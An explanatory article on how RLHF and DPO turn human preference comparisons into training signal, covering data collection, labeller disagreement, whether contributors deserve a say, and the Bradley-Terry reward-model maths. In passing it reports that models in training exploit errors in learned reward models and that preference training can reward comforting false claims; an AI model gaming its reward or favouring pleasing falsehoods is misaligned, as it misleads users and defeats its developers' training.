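# How RLHF and DPO turn human judgments into training signal, and who captures the value

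## Where human judgments enter the training of a chat model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) train a language model on people's opinions of its answers. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer collects many thousands of these choices and adjusts the model to produce the preferred kind of answer more often. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and most leading chat models since then have gone through some form of preference training. The choices come from paid workers, users of the products and volunteers, while the revenue goes first to the companies that sell the models. Engineers understand fairly well how a choice changes the model, but people still disagree about what the choice is worth and who should benefit from it.

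### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model handles text in tokens, small pieces about the size of a short word. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one of them, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text a person sends is the *prompt*, and the text that comes back is the *answer*. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is therefore a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Researchers call such a rule a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Training a policy means moving probability from some answers to others.

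The first stage is *pre-training*. Developers run a very large amount of text, most of it from the web, through the model and adjust its internal numbers (its parameters) so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but is poor at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to continue. It produced George W. Bush, followed by the governor of Florida, John McCain, an executive order, and a remark on the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through the later stages of training, gave two sentences on Bush and his terms of office. Both models had learned the fact, but only Tülu had learned to treat the words as a question.

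Pre-training achieves its objective. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to the objective itself, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

*Supervised fine-tuning* closes part of the gap by training the base model on prompts paired with good answers, using the same next-token objective as before. Developers usually exclude the prompt's tokens from the loss, so that the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them. Special markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In the early recipes, people wrote most of the answers, and about ten thousand examples were enough. The recipe for Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI published in full, uses about a million examples, mostly machine-written.

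A developer could stop after instruction tuning, and after ChatGPT appeared many thought they should. Lambert recalls that "Instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase in 2023. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had already pointed out that training by imitation treats all departures from the example alike, so in principle an invented fact is penalized no more than a harmless synonym. Imitation also trains the model to copy every example in the set, including the bad ones. Judgments between two finished answers avoid both problems. They apply to the whole answer, so a person can let one false claim outweigh a page of good prose, and they mark something for the model to avoid as well as something to copy.

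A more practical reason is that judging is easier than writing. Most people can tell a clear explanation of a tax rule from a muddled one, but far fewer could write the clear one.

### When no answer key exists

Some prompts need no human judgment. If the prompt is a sum, a program can compare the answer with the known result. At the other extreme, Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* compares two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different chat model at Lambert's request. Both poems are competent, neither is right or wrong, and no program could return a verdict that anyone would have to accept. Much of what people type into a chat model falls between these extremes.

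Suppose a tenant writes: "My landlord is keeping my deposit and won't tell me why. What can I do?" The model produces two answers.

- **Answer A** is short and accurate. Write to the landlord, ask for an itemised list of deductions, and set a date for the reply. If none comes, a small-claims court may hear the case; deadlines and penalties depend on where the tenant lives.
- **Answer B** is three times as long and a good deal kinder. It sympathises, it assures the tenant that these disputes usually end well, and it covers most of the same steps. It also contains one error: the claim that any landlord who gives no reasons must by law pay back double. Some places have a penalty like that, and many do not.

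Suppose the developer pays many people, called *labellers*, to judge the pair, and 69% of them prefer A.

The 31% who chose B were not necessarily careless. Some probably thought that a worried tenant needs calming first. Others did not know the law, so the error looked like useful information to them. A program with a database of tenancy law might catch the false claim about double repayment, but it could not determine how much extra reading a warmer answer is worth. So the developer measures how often people prefer one answer to the other instead of measuring correctness.

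Lambert stresses in *Preference Data* that the preferred answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the one beside it. A model can still learn something from the choice when both answers are wrong. But the training procedure does not distinguish answers preferred because they are true from answers preferred because they are comforting. If 69% of the labellers had picked B instead, the same training would have made the false claim about the landlord more likely to appear.

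### Who supplies the judgments

A *contributor* is anyone whose judgments go into training, paid or not. Most paid contributors work through a *data vendor*, a company that recruits labellers and sells their work to AI developers. Stiennon and colleagues recruited theirs on the freelancing site Upwork and through two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors. AI developers still use paid labellers. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the model's training and testing, has a section on crowd workers. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' policies, quotes a passage on workers whom Anthropic engages through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Lambert believes that professional workforces produce the preference data for the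 most popular models.

Users supply judgments while using the products. ChatGPT has at times shown a user two answers and asked which is better, and many chat applications put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. The image generator Midjourney offers several pictures for every request and trains on the user's pick. Users can't always tell how their clicks are used, since some companies train on them and others use them only to find out which of two models people prefer.

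Some volunteers visit websites specifically to judge model answers. The best known is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or for a tie.

The remaining source of judgments is a language model, which a developer can prompt to compare two answers. This is called *AI feedback* and costs far less than human work. Some pairs don't need to be compared at all, because the way they are produced determines which answer is preferred. Lambert describes asking a model for a poem about a goldfish in which each sentence begins with the letter g, then asking again without that condition. The first poem goes into the data as the preferred answer to the full request, and the second as the rejected one.

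### A short history

People had trained simple agents by scoring their actions for years before anyone applied the idea to chat. Most later work descends from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. They wanted to teach behaviour that a person can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Contractors took three to five seconds to choose the better of two video clips, each one or two seconds long. A second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. Teaching a new behaviour such as the backflip took about an hour of human time, and people had to look at less than 1% of what the agent did. Stiennon and colleagues brought the method to text in 2020. They collected comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, released 64,832 of them,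 and trained a model whose summaries people preferred to the post author's own 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had learned by imitation alone. (Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries; correcting for length took about five points off the largest model's result.) In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to instructions in general with InstructGPT. Later that year OpenAI announced ChatGPT, which it said was trained with the same methods and slight changes in data collection. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) then introduced a way to train on the comparisons directly, without a separate network to predict them or reinforcement learning. Open developers took it up that autumn, once they had found that it needed a lower learning rate, meaning smaller steps in training.

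### Preference training among other signals in 2026

For about a year after ChatGPT's release, training after supervised fine-tuning relied almost entirely on human comparisons. It now uses other signals as well.

The largest recent addition is the automatically checked reward. A program compares the model's result with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns a score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends using such a check wherever one exists and making tasks checkable if at all possible. It reasons that the check returns the same score every time at almost no cost, and that the developer knows exactly what the model is being trained to do. A network trained to predict human preferences only approximates them, and the model being trained tends to exploit its errors. The guide concedes that open-ended helpfulness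 mostly can't be checked this way, and the tenant's question is an example.

Written scoring rubrics are meant as a middle option. A rubric splits answer quality into separate criteria, a language model marks each one, and a formula combines the marks into a single score. One rubric that Lambert reproduces, for a prompt about a museum exhibit, has hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture) and softer principles (engaging language, no needless detail). For the tenant, a rubric might require that the answer suggest a written request for an itemised list and make no unqualified claim about penalties. Answer B would fail the second criterion, provided that the rubric's writer had thought to include it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) identifies the approach's drawback as a strong dependence on the quality of the judge.

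When training uses a rubric, human judgment enters through the rubric's contents and weights. A person or a model has to decide what to include and how much each item counts, which is the same choice between warmth and accuracy that labellers made when they picked A or B. Developers often have a model draft a rubric for each prompt, which puts human judgment one step further from the training signal.

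The published evidence favours using the new signals alongside comparisons rather than in place of them, though it mostly tests checks against rubrics and leaves out human comparisons. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites work in which combining checked rewards for questions with a definite answer and rubric rewards for open-ended ones did better than using either alone. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines a rubric score, an overall score and checks in code into one reward for each answer.

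Complete training recipes combine preferences with checked rewards in different ways. Tülu 3 trains on a million supervised examples, then about a million preference pairs, and then a small run of checked rewards on some ten thousand prompts. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model, used checked rewards first and at large scale, then added preferences near the end to polish the result. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a more recent open model, describes a recipe that varies by type of task. Each prompt with a checkable answer has its own verifier. For other prompts, a judge model trained on curated preference pairs compares the new answer with a fixed reference answer and deducts marks for excessive length. A different judge scores research reports against a rubric, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

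Several developers have added a stage in which they train a set of specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and then train one final model to imitate them all. A comparison may therefore influence the final model indirectly, through a specialist that learned from it.

Outsiders cannot say how much of any leading commercial model comes from human comparisons. Lambert, who has trained open models for years, calls the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models unknown, and adds that as of 2026 no open model has been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The companies' own documents give little detail. OpenAI's summary of the training content of GPT-6 Astra, which EU law requires, lists public data, data from partnerships, synthetic data and human-generated text, and gives the amount of text only as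 "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three options. OpenAI's safety overview for the same model attributes better behaviour partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could refer to labellers, rubrics or unit tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 starts its sections on training data, crowd workers and usage policy on the same page. Anyone who wants to estimate how much human judgments contribute has to work from the open recipes and older papers, then guess how closely the commercial models resemble them.

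## What a comparison records, and whose judgment it is

A *comparison* is a record of a prompt, two answers to it, and which answer a person preferred. For the tenant with the missing deposit, the record holds the tenant's message, answer A (short and accurate), answer B (longer, kinder and wrong about double repayment), and a mark beside the preferred one. In a longer conversation, the prompt includes all the earlier turns. Most training sets leave out the reason for the choice and usually the strength of the preference, and many leave out who chose.

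A *rating* is a score for one answer on its own, such as four out of five. Ratings carry more information than rankings, because a developer can turn ratings into a ranking but cannot recover the ratings from the ranking. They are also harder to pool, since one person's four may be another person's three. In a *correction*, a person rewrites the answer. Developers can turn corrections into comparisons by storing the rewrite as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one, assuming the rewrite is better.

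A comparison can look identical to a *vote* on the screen, but the two are treated differently afterwards. Election officials must count every valid ballot, and the tally decides the result. A developer who collects comparisons has not promised to count them all or to be bound by them, and may discard some, give other data more weight or overrule them.

### How developers collect comparisons

Lambert calls preference collection one of the most opaque parts of the process, so the fullest public description is still an old one. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected about 160,000 comparisons. A worker wrote a message on any subject, saw two answers, and picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continued from that answer and typically yielded about four comparisons.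 In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer.

Bai and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to define "helpful" or "harmless" and mostly let workers interpret the words, but they still gave a fair amount of guidance. In a page of examples, they warned about invented facts, statistics and websites, and explained that a person in a difficult personal situation may need empathy, while a person with a practical question wants a concise reply. The tenant is in a difficult situation and has a practical question, so a worker following the guidance could pick B for its kindness or A for its brevity. Only a worker who knew the law, or looked it up, would see that the warning about false claims counted against B. The researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and found that workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

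In commercial projects, the AI developer and the data vendor agree on the instructions, which can include long lists of corner cases and priorities.

The worker usually records the choice on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's interface had eight points, four on each side, so a worker could not record a tie. The instructions told workers to press a button near the middle when the answers were equally good or equally bad. The researchers then dropped every comparison with the weakest preference and treated the rest as choices between A and B, all with equal weight.

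That reduction can change the result. Suppose 100 workers judge the tenant's pair, 69 choose A and 31 choose B, and 9 of those who chose B press the weakest button while no one who chose A does. Dropping those 9 choices from the training set raises A's share from 69% to 76% (69 of 91). Among the remaining choices, a worker who found B far better counts the same as one who found it somewhat better.

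Another risk is that workers who judge answers to their own messages will reward agreement with what they already think. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with asking whether the person who writes the prompt should also judge the answers. Giving the two jobs to different people would reduce the problem, but this is hardly practical in a live conversation, where somebody else would have to choose each reply.

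The answers being compared should come from the model in training or a closely related one. Researchers call such data *on-policy*. Preference training shifts probability among the answers a model is likely to give, so judgments about mistakes that only another model makes are of little use, and they leave the model's own mistakes unjudged. Lambert admits that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, though many developers work as if it were real. The Anthropic group retrained its models roughly once a week for about five weeks and gave the workers each new version. Workers preferred the resulting models, and a controlled experiment with a fixed dataset size supported this finding. The control matters because the pool of workers had changed during the project and, the researchers thought, had probably improved.

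### How far people agree

Bai and colleagues started with US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. The researchers rated these people on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, kept those who did well, and added workers from Upwork. They did not select workers for picking the "right" answers. They conjectured that people who wrote well would also judge well, and hoped that data from a varied crowd would be as worthwhile as a smaller, heavily checked dataset.

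Afterwards, Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 comparisons themselves. They agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and called this agreement poor. They also suspected that the sample was unlucky, because their reward model, the network trained to predict the workers' choices, was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

The labellers whom Ouyang and colleagues screened for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. This is not quite comparable with Anthropic's 63%, which measures agreement between workers and their employers. The Anthropic group also had workers review each other's conversations, but gave up on using the results to measure quality. Choosing between answers became harder as conversations became more sophisticated, so workers who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement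 scores. Firing workers for low agreement would have removed some of the most useful ones.

Low agreement can also accurately reflect a divided population. If 69% of people really prefer A, two people drawn at random will agree about the tenant's pair only 57% of the time (0.69² + 0.31²), even if each has a firm and considered view. An overall rate of 73% would result if every pair split people 84 to 16. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research in which disagreement among judges comes from ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation or differing values, and argues that the way developers aggregate it determines which readings are kept.

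Some of the recorded choices may not be preferences at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) applies sixty years of survey research to this problem. People asked the same political question months apart often gave close to random answers, and people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. Labellers may also interpret the same word differently. "Helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another, which is enough to explain a split over the tenant. In that case, more labellers won't help, and the developer should fix the question.

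Ghafouri and colleagues tested two datasets of human feedback on AI. When they removed the people whose answers were most inconsistent, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of judges would flip some close calls. More worryingly, they found that the inconsistency leans in a particular direction, so averaging doesn't cancel it. The result concerns ratings of harm, where opinions are contested. They accept that many ordinary comparisons, with one answer clearly better, probably reflect stable preferences.

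Ratings collected for *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support their users' agency, also suggest that individual raters are noisy. In that study, 468 paid online workers scored 900 answers. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others was 0.32, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. OpenAI's model o3 reached 0.58 against the human average. When the researchers examined the cases where o3 and the workers differed, they tended to side with o3, though they had also written the criteria.

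### What the judgment is for

A developer has to know what the labellers were supposed to agree with before deciding whether 63% is a bad number. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely specify this, and describes three roles a labeller might have.

In *extension*, labellers stand in for the developer's own staff, who have no time to judge every pair. If the staff think accuracy matters more than warmth, everyone who chose B made a mistake, and even a unanimous choice of B would give the developer no reason to change its mind.

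When a comparison is *evidence*, the labellers know something that the developer does not. For the tenant's pair, they may know such things as whether landlords who give no reasons must by law pay back double, or what sort of answer worried tenants like to receive. A developer who disagrees with reliable labellers on either question should reconsider.

Under *authority*, labellers make the decision, and the developer has a reason to follow it because of who they are, even if it thinks they chose badly. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone labeller has this standing. A group might acquire it if the group is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to accept its decisions. The group would then work as a sort of "mini-legislature".

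Each role calls for a different way of running the same project:

| Role | Whom to hire for the tenant's pair | How to check their work | What to do with a 69–31 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People whose picks match those of the developer's staff | Against pairs the staff have already judged | Record A as the winner and treat the rest as noise |
| Evidence about the law | Housing lawyers or advisers | Against one another | Usually take the majority view |
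| Evidence about tenants' preferences | A representative sample of tenants, or people who know tenants well | Not by agreement, since tenants may differ | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Not by agreement, and not against the staff's picks | Settle by a fair rule; majority rule is the usual start, perhaps with extra weight for minorities |

Combining roles can defeat the purpose. If a developer wants the public's decision but removes the members of the public who disagree with its staff, it no longer gets that decision. Coyne places InstructGPT under extension, because its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and the Anthropic project under evidence, because it let the workers interpret the key words. But the Anthropic researchers also gave guidance on hard cases in a Slack channel, which mixed their own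 judgment into the evidence, and the page of worked examples had much the same effect.

Coyne suspects that vague instructions partly explain why labellers agree so little. A labeller told to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own opinion. This is plausible but untested. A cheap test would be to show the tenant's pair to two groups, asking one which answer best fits the company's policy and the other which answer most tenants would prefer.

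Coyne recommends splitting up the judgment. Lawyers would check the claim about double repayment. The company could set the tone, since Coyne thinks it has a legitimate interest in how its own product talks. A representative group would decide questions such as whether an assistant should take a side on rent control. Somebody still has to decide how much a false claim weighs against a kind manner, and Coyne accepts that this again raises the question of which of the three should decide. Any project that reduces everything to one score sets those weights, usually without discussing them.

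### What a wider sample changes

If labellers are supposed to represent people in general, it matters how they were chosen. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tested how much it matters in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific, including samples matched to the census in the UK and the US. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, many on subjects that mattered to them or that people around them argued about. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what made an answer good.

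They then turned the ratings into pairwise wins and losses and used these to rank the models. The ranking depended on who took part. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among people in the US, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Random groups of 100 people disagreed a good deal about which of the top ten models was best. Some of the variation came from people raising different subjects, but preferences also differed among people who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

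In another experiment, researchers had small panels choose one model for everybody, then measured how well each panel's favourite suited other people. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. Panels of 100 American men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white Americans did better for the population on average, but worse for people who were not white. Choosing among finished models is simpler than training one, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it gives some reason to worry about a dataset in which about 20 Americans produced most of the judgments.

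Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four shown, compared with 25% for a random pick. Kirk and colleagues note that the sample still skews white, Western and educated.

Before the conversations, each participant wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted all 1,500 answers by the values people mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49%, and no other value passed 23%. People meant different things by truth. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side presented so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted facts that others would find offensive.

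People openly disagreed on two subjects. About 15% mentioned whether an AI should seem human, and of those, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. About 11% mentioned restrictions on what it may say, and of those, 65% were for them and 23% against.

The study supports the claim of open conflict better than the claim that few values are shared. Participants wrote about 40 words each, off the top of their heads, and a person who didn't mention politeness may have taken it for granted. No participant asked for less truthfulness. The coding of the answers is also uncertain. A second researcher independently coded a tenth of them and agreed only moderately with the first (0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also argue that a single reward model is unlikely to represent preferences this varied, but they did not train one to test this.

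They also checked the facts in 50 of the conversations. Nine of the twelve answers that made factual claims contained an error. In two cases the participant had picked the option with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it shows the tenant's problem happening in practice.

### Whether developers owe contributors a say

Some people argue that developers owe contributors a say in writing the rules they apply. They reason that written instructions never settle every case, so labellers settle the rest, and their choices affect everyone who uses the model. People who settle a rule in practice, or who have to live with it, should therefore have some part in making it, or so they think.

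Kirk and colleagues make the moral argument that taking part knowingly can be valuable in itself, as an act of justice. They consider participation in RLHF thin, and write that effective participation "requires being asked and being heard". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale want decisions about how models behave to move from private companies to more open procedures that involve more kinds of people.

Labelling instructions do leave gaps. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, and the comparison fits labellers equally well. A judge looks for the rule in statutes and earlier cases and, when these support more than one outcome, chooses on grounds of justice, fairness or policy. A labeller told to prefer the "helpful" one of the tenant's two answers is in the same position, but unlike a judge, usually records no reasons for others to examine.

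Settling cases does not by itself give labellers a right over the rules. Judges fill gaps in statutes every day without gaining any right to rewrite them. People normally treat discretion as a reason to constrain whoever has it, and Caputo treats the risk that powerful decision-makers will depart from the public's wishes as a central problem of legal theory. Having to live with the rules is a better reason to give someone a say, but it applies to every user of the model and to many people who never use it, so it gives labellers a claim only as members of the public.

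The developer can reply, with good reason, that it hires labellers to apply a standard, not to set one. An exam marker who dislikes the marking scheme can complain to the exam board, but she can't award marks by her own scheme, and the candidates would have a grievance if she did. Coyne adds that keeping the decision with the developer leaves someone clearly responsible when the model does harm. PRISM's panels also support the developer's case, since paid labellers are a narrow group and giving them a binding vote could leave other people worse off.

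The reply works only if there is a standard to apply. The Anthropic researchers said they mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and an employer who does that can't then say the workers were merely following the rules. A developer also can't hire labellers to copy its staff's opinions and present the model as reflecting what people in general prefer. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that it lets a company appear to hand off responsibility it has kept.

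So labellers have a good claim, short of a vote, to instructions on whose view to give, a place to record their reasons, and an answer from someone responsible when they object to a rule. Hearing their objections is fair, and also useful because labellers see cases that the people who wrote the instructions didn't foresee. The case for binding votes is strongest on contested political questions, but there it favours a representative sample of the public, in which a labeller would have the same chance of being chosen as anyone else. The argument that labellers were hired to apply someone else's standard doesn't apply to users and volunteers, who weren't hired and usually receive no standard.

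## How comparisons train a reward model

After labelling, the developer has a long list of prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The list covers only answers that somebody has judged, but a policy in training keeps producing new ones. To score those, the developer uses the comparisons to train a separate network, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a single number.

### From two scores to a prediction

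Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that can already hold a conversation. At every token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, often several thousand, called the *hidden state*. The last part of the network normally turns this list into probabilities for the next token. In the standard design that Lambert describes, a much smaller part, the *reward head*, replaces it. The reward head multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The developer feeds in the prompt and the complete answer, and the reward head turns the hidden state at the final token into one score. Suppose a reward model gives 1.2 to answer A, the short and accurate reply to the tenant, and 0.4 to answer B, the kinder one with the false claim about double repayment.

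Learning from choices requires a rule that turns two scores into a prediction of what a labeller will pick. Most developers use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that everything under comparison has a strength, and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Strengths must be positive and a network's scores can be any number, so developers use exp(score) as the strength, where exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x:

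P(A preferred to B) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

For the tenant's pair, the strengths are 3.32 and 1.49, so the reward model predicts that 69% of labellers will choose A (3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49) = 0.69).

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(score of A) gives an equivalent form, with *d* for A's score minus B's:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, so a score of 1.2 doesn't by itself show whether an answer is good. Labellers also compare only answers to the same prompt, so no comparison shows whether the tenant's answer A, at 1.2, is better than a poem written for a different prompt, at 2.0.

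### The loss, and how one choice moves the scores

A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a prediction was, and training adjusts the network to make it smaller. Here the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. It is −ln(0.69), or 0.37, if the labeller chose A, and −ln(0.31), or 1.17, if the labeller chose B. The loss uses a logarithm because the probability of a set of independent choices is the product of their probabilities, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum that a program can work through one comparison at a time.

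The slope of the loss determines how far each score moves. Let *d* be the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's, and *p* the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. The loss is ln(1 + exp(−d)), and its slope with respect to *d* is −(1 − p). Training therefore pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down by equal amounts, in proportion to 1 − p. The lower the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice, the more the scores move.

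With a step size of 0.5 (far larger than any real one), the two possible choices have these effects:

| Labeller's choice | Loss | Push on A | Push on B | A's new score | B's new score | New predicted chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | +0.31 | −0.31 | 1.355 | 0.245 | 75% |
| B | 1.17 | −0.69 | +0.69 | 0.855 | 0.745 | 53% |

Now suppose 100 labellers judge the pair, and 69 choose A while 31 choose B. At a gap of 0.8, each choice of A pushes the gap wider by 0.31, and each choice of B pushes it narrower by 0.69. Each side's pushes total 21.4, so they cancel and the gap stays at 0.8. From any other starting point, training would move the gap towards 0.8. The trained gap therefore reflects the share of people who chose A but not how strongly they felt, since 69 mild preferences and 69 strong ones produce the same gap.

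When Meta trained Llama 2, it tried to capture some of the strength of each preference by adding a margin to the loss. If a labeller rated one answer 5 and the other 2, the gap between the reward model's scores had to be 3 wider to get the same loss as without the margin. Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after finding that it helped less at larger scale.

When labellers unanimously prefer one answer, the loss keeps shrinking as the gap between the two scores widens. A gap of 2.9 corresponds to 95% agreement and one of 4.6 to 99%, but no finite gap corresponds to 100%. In practice, developers stop training long before this matters, usually after one pass through the data. They also have to be careful when labellers rank several answers to one prompt, as InstructGPT's labellers did. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs that all depend on the same few judgments,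 so the researchers averaged the loss over those pairs to stop that prompt from outweighing the rest.

### How a choice changes the scores of answers nobody judged

A network computes every score with the same weights, so changing them to raise one answer's score also changes the scores of other answers. The table leaves out this effect and shows the two scores as independent numbers.

Suppose a toy reward model's hidden state has just two numbers, one for brevity and one for warmth. Answer A is (1, 0) and answer B is (0, 1). The reward head's weights are 1.2 for brevity and 0.4 for warmth, so A again scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. A labeller picks B. With the same step as before, the weight on brevity falls to 0.855 and the weight on warmth rises to 0.745.

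Another user asks about a worrying blood test. A brisk answer has the hidden state (0.9, 0.1) and a gentle one (0.2, 0.9). Before the labeller judged the tenant's pair, the brisk answer scored 1.12 and the gentle one 0.60, so the reward model predicted that 63% of people would prefer the brisk one. Afterwards, both scored 0.84 and the model predicted an even split, although no one had compared the two medical answers.

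In general, an update to the reward head changes any other answer's score by

step size × (1 − p) × (hidden state of preferred − hidden state of rejected) · (hidden state of the other answer)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. An answer gains if it resembles the preferred answer in the respects in which the preferred and rejected ones differ. Real training takes tiny steps and adjusts the layers below the reward head too, so the hidden states themselves move, and their numbers don't come with labels such as "warmth". But the spill-over is what makes a reward model useful, since otherwise it could score only the answers it had been trained on. It also means that a careless choice about a deposit can do a little damage to medical advice.

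How much a network learns from a comparison depends on what it already represents. A labeller's preference for a correct proof is of limited help if the network can't distinguish that proof from the wrong one. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models on the same two collections of comparisons, starting from different language models. On maths, the reward models built on a small Qwen model that was already good at the subject beat even Llama-based reward models ten times the size.

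### What happens when labellers disagree

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has one strength, which people perceive with some noise. That describes the tenant's pair poorly if some labellers want comfort and others want accuracy. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the labeller was or how they read the instructions. They proved that standard training combines people's choices the way a *Borda count* does. In a Borda count, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets a point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

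Training settles when the pushes described above cancel for each score, which happens when the reward model predicts as many wins for each answer as labellers gave it. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins against the same set of answers. So, if labellers compare every pair of answers equally often, ranking the answers by score is the same as ranking them by total wins.

Counting wins doesn't measure how much better each winning answer is. Suppose we compare the tenant's answer A with a version that adds a paragraph on free legal help. Of every 100 tenants, 80 don't need the paragraph and value the plain answer at 6 and the longer one at 5. The other 20 can't afford the court fee and value the plain answer at 1 and the longer one at 9.

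| | Plain answer | With legal help |
|---|---|---|
| Value to each of 80 tenants | 6 | 5 |
| Value to each of 20 tenants | 1 | 9 |
| Average value | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Share who choose it | 80% | 20% |
| Score after training | 1.39 higher | |

The longer answer is better on average, but the plain one gets the higher score. The comparisons and the scores would be the same even if the 20 tenants valued the paragraph at 900. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a college-advice chatbot learns from mostly well-off customers to stop mentioning Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income American students. They also proved that no method, whatever its loss function, can always recover the ranking by average value if it sees only who won each comparison.

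Ignoring intensity has some merit. A rule that gives extra weight to strong feelings also gives it to fanatics and to people who exaggerate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. That is a fair reason to avoid adding up raw strengths of feeling, but a weaker reason to accept the result for the tenants, because a developer could discover their need by asking them why they chose as they did.

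With three or more answers, the one that most labellers prefer to each of the others can still fail to get the highest score. Suppose we add an answer C, a sympathetic note with no practical advice. Sixty labellers rank the answers A, B, C, and forty who want reassurance above all rank them B, C, A. Each labeller judges all three pairs. A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by the same margin, for 120 wins. B gets 40 wins against A and all 100 against C, for 140. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives B a score of 1.55, A 1.24 and C 0, so B scores highest even though it contains the false claim and most labellers prefer A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of Borda counting, which can pass over an option that beats every other head to head.

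In the same example, the labellers who favour A have a reason to lie. If all sixty claimed to prefer C to B, B would drop to 80 wins, C would rise to 100, and A would come first. To plan this, they would need to know something about the other answers and the other labellers' views. An organised group could manage it more easily than an individual paid by the task.

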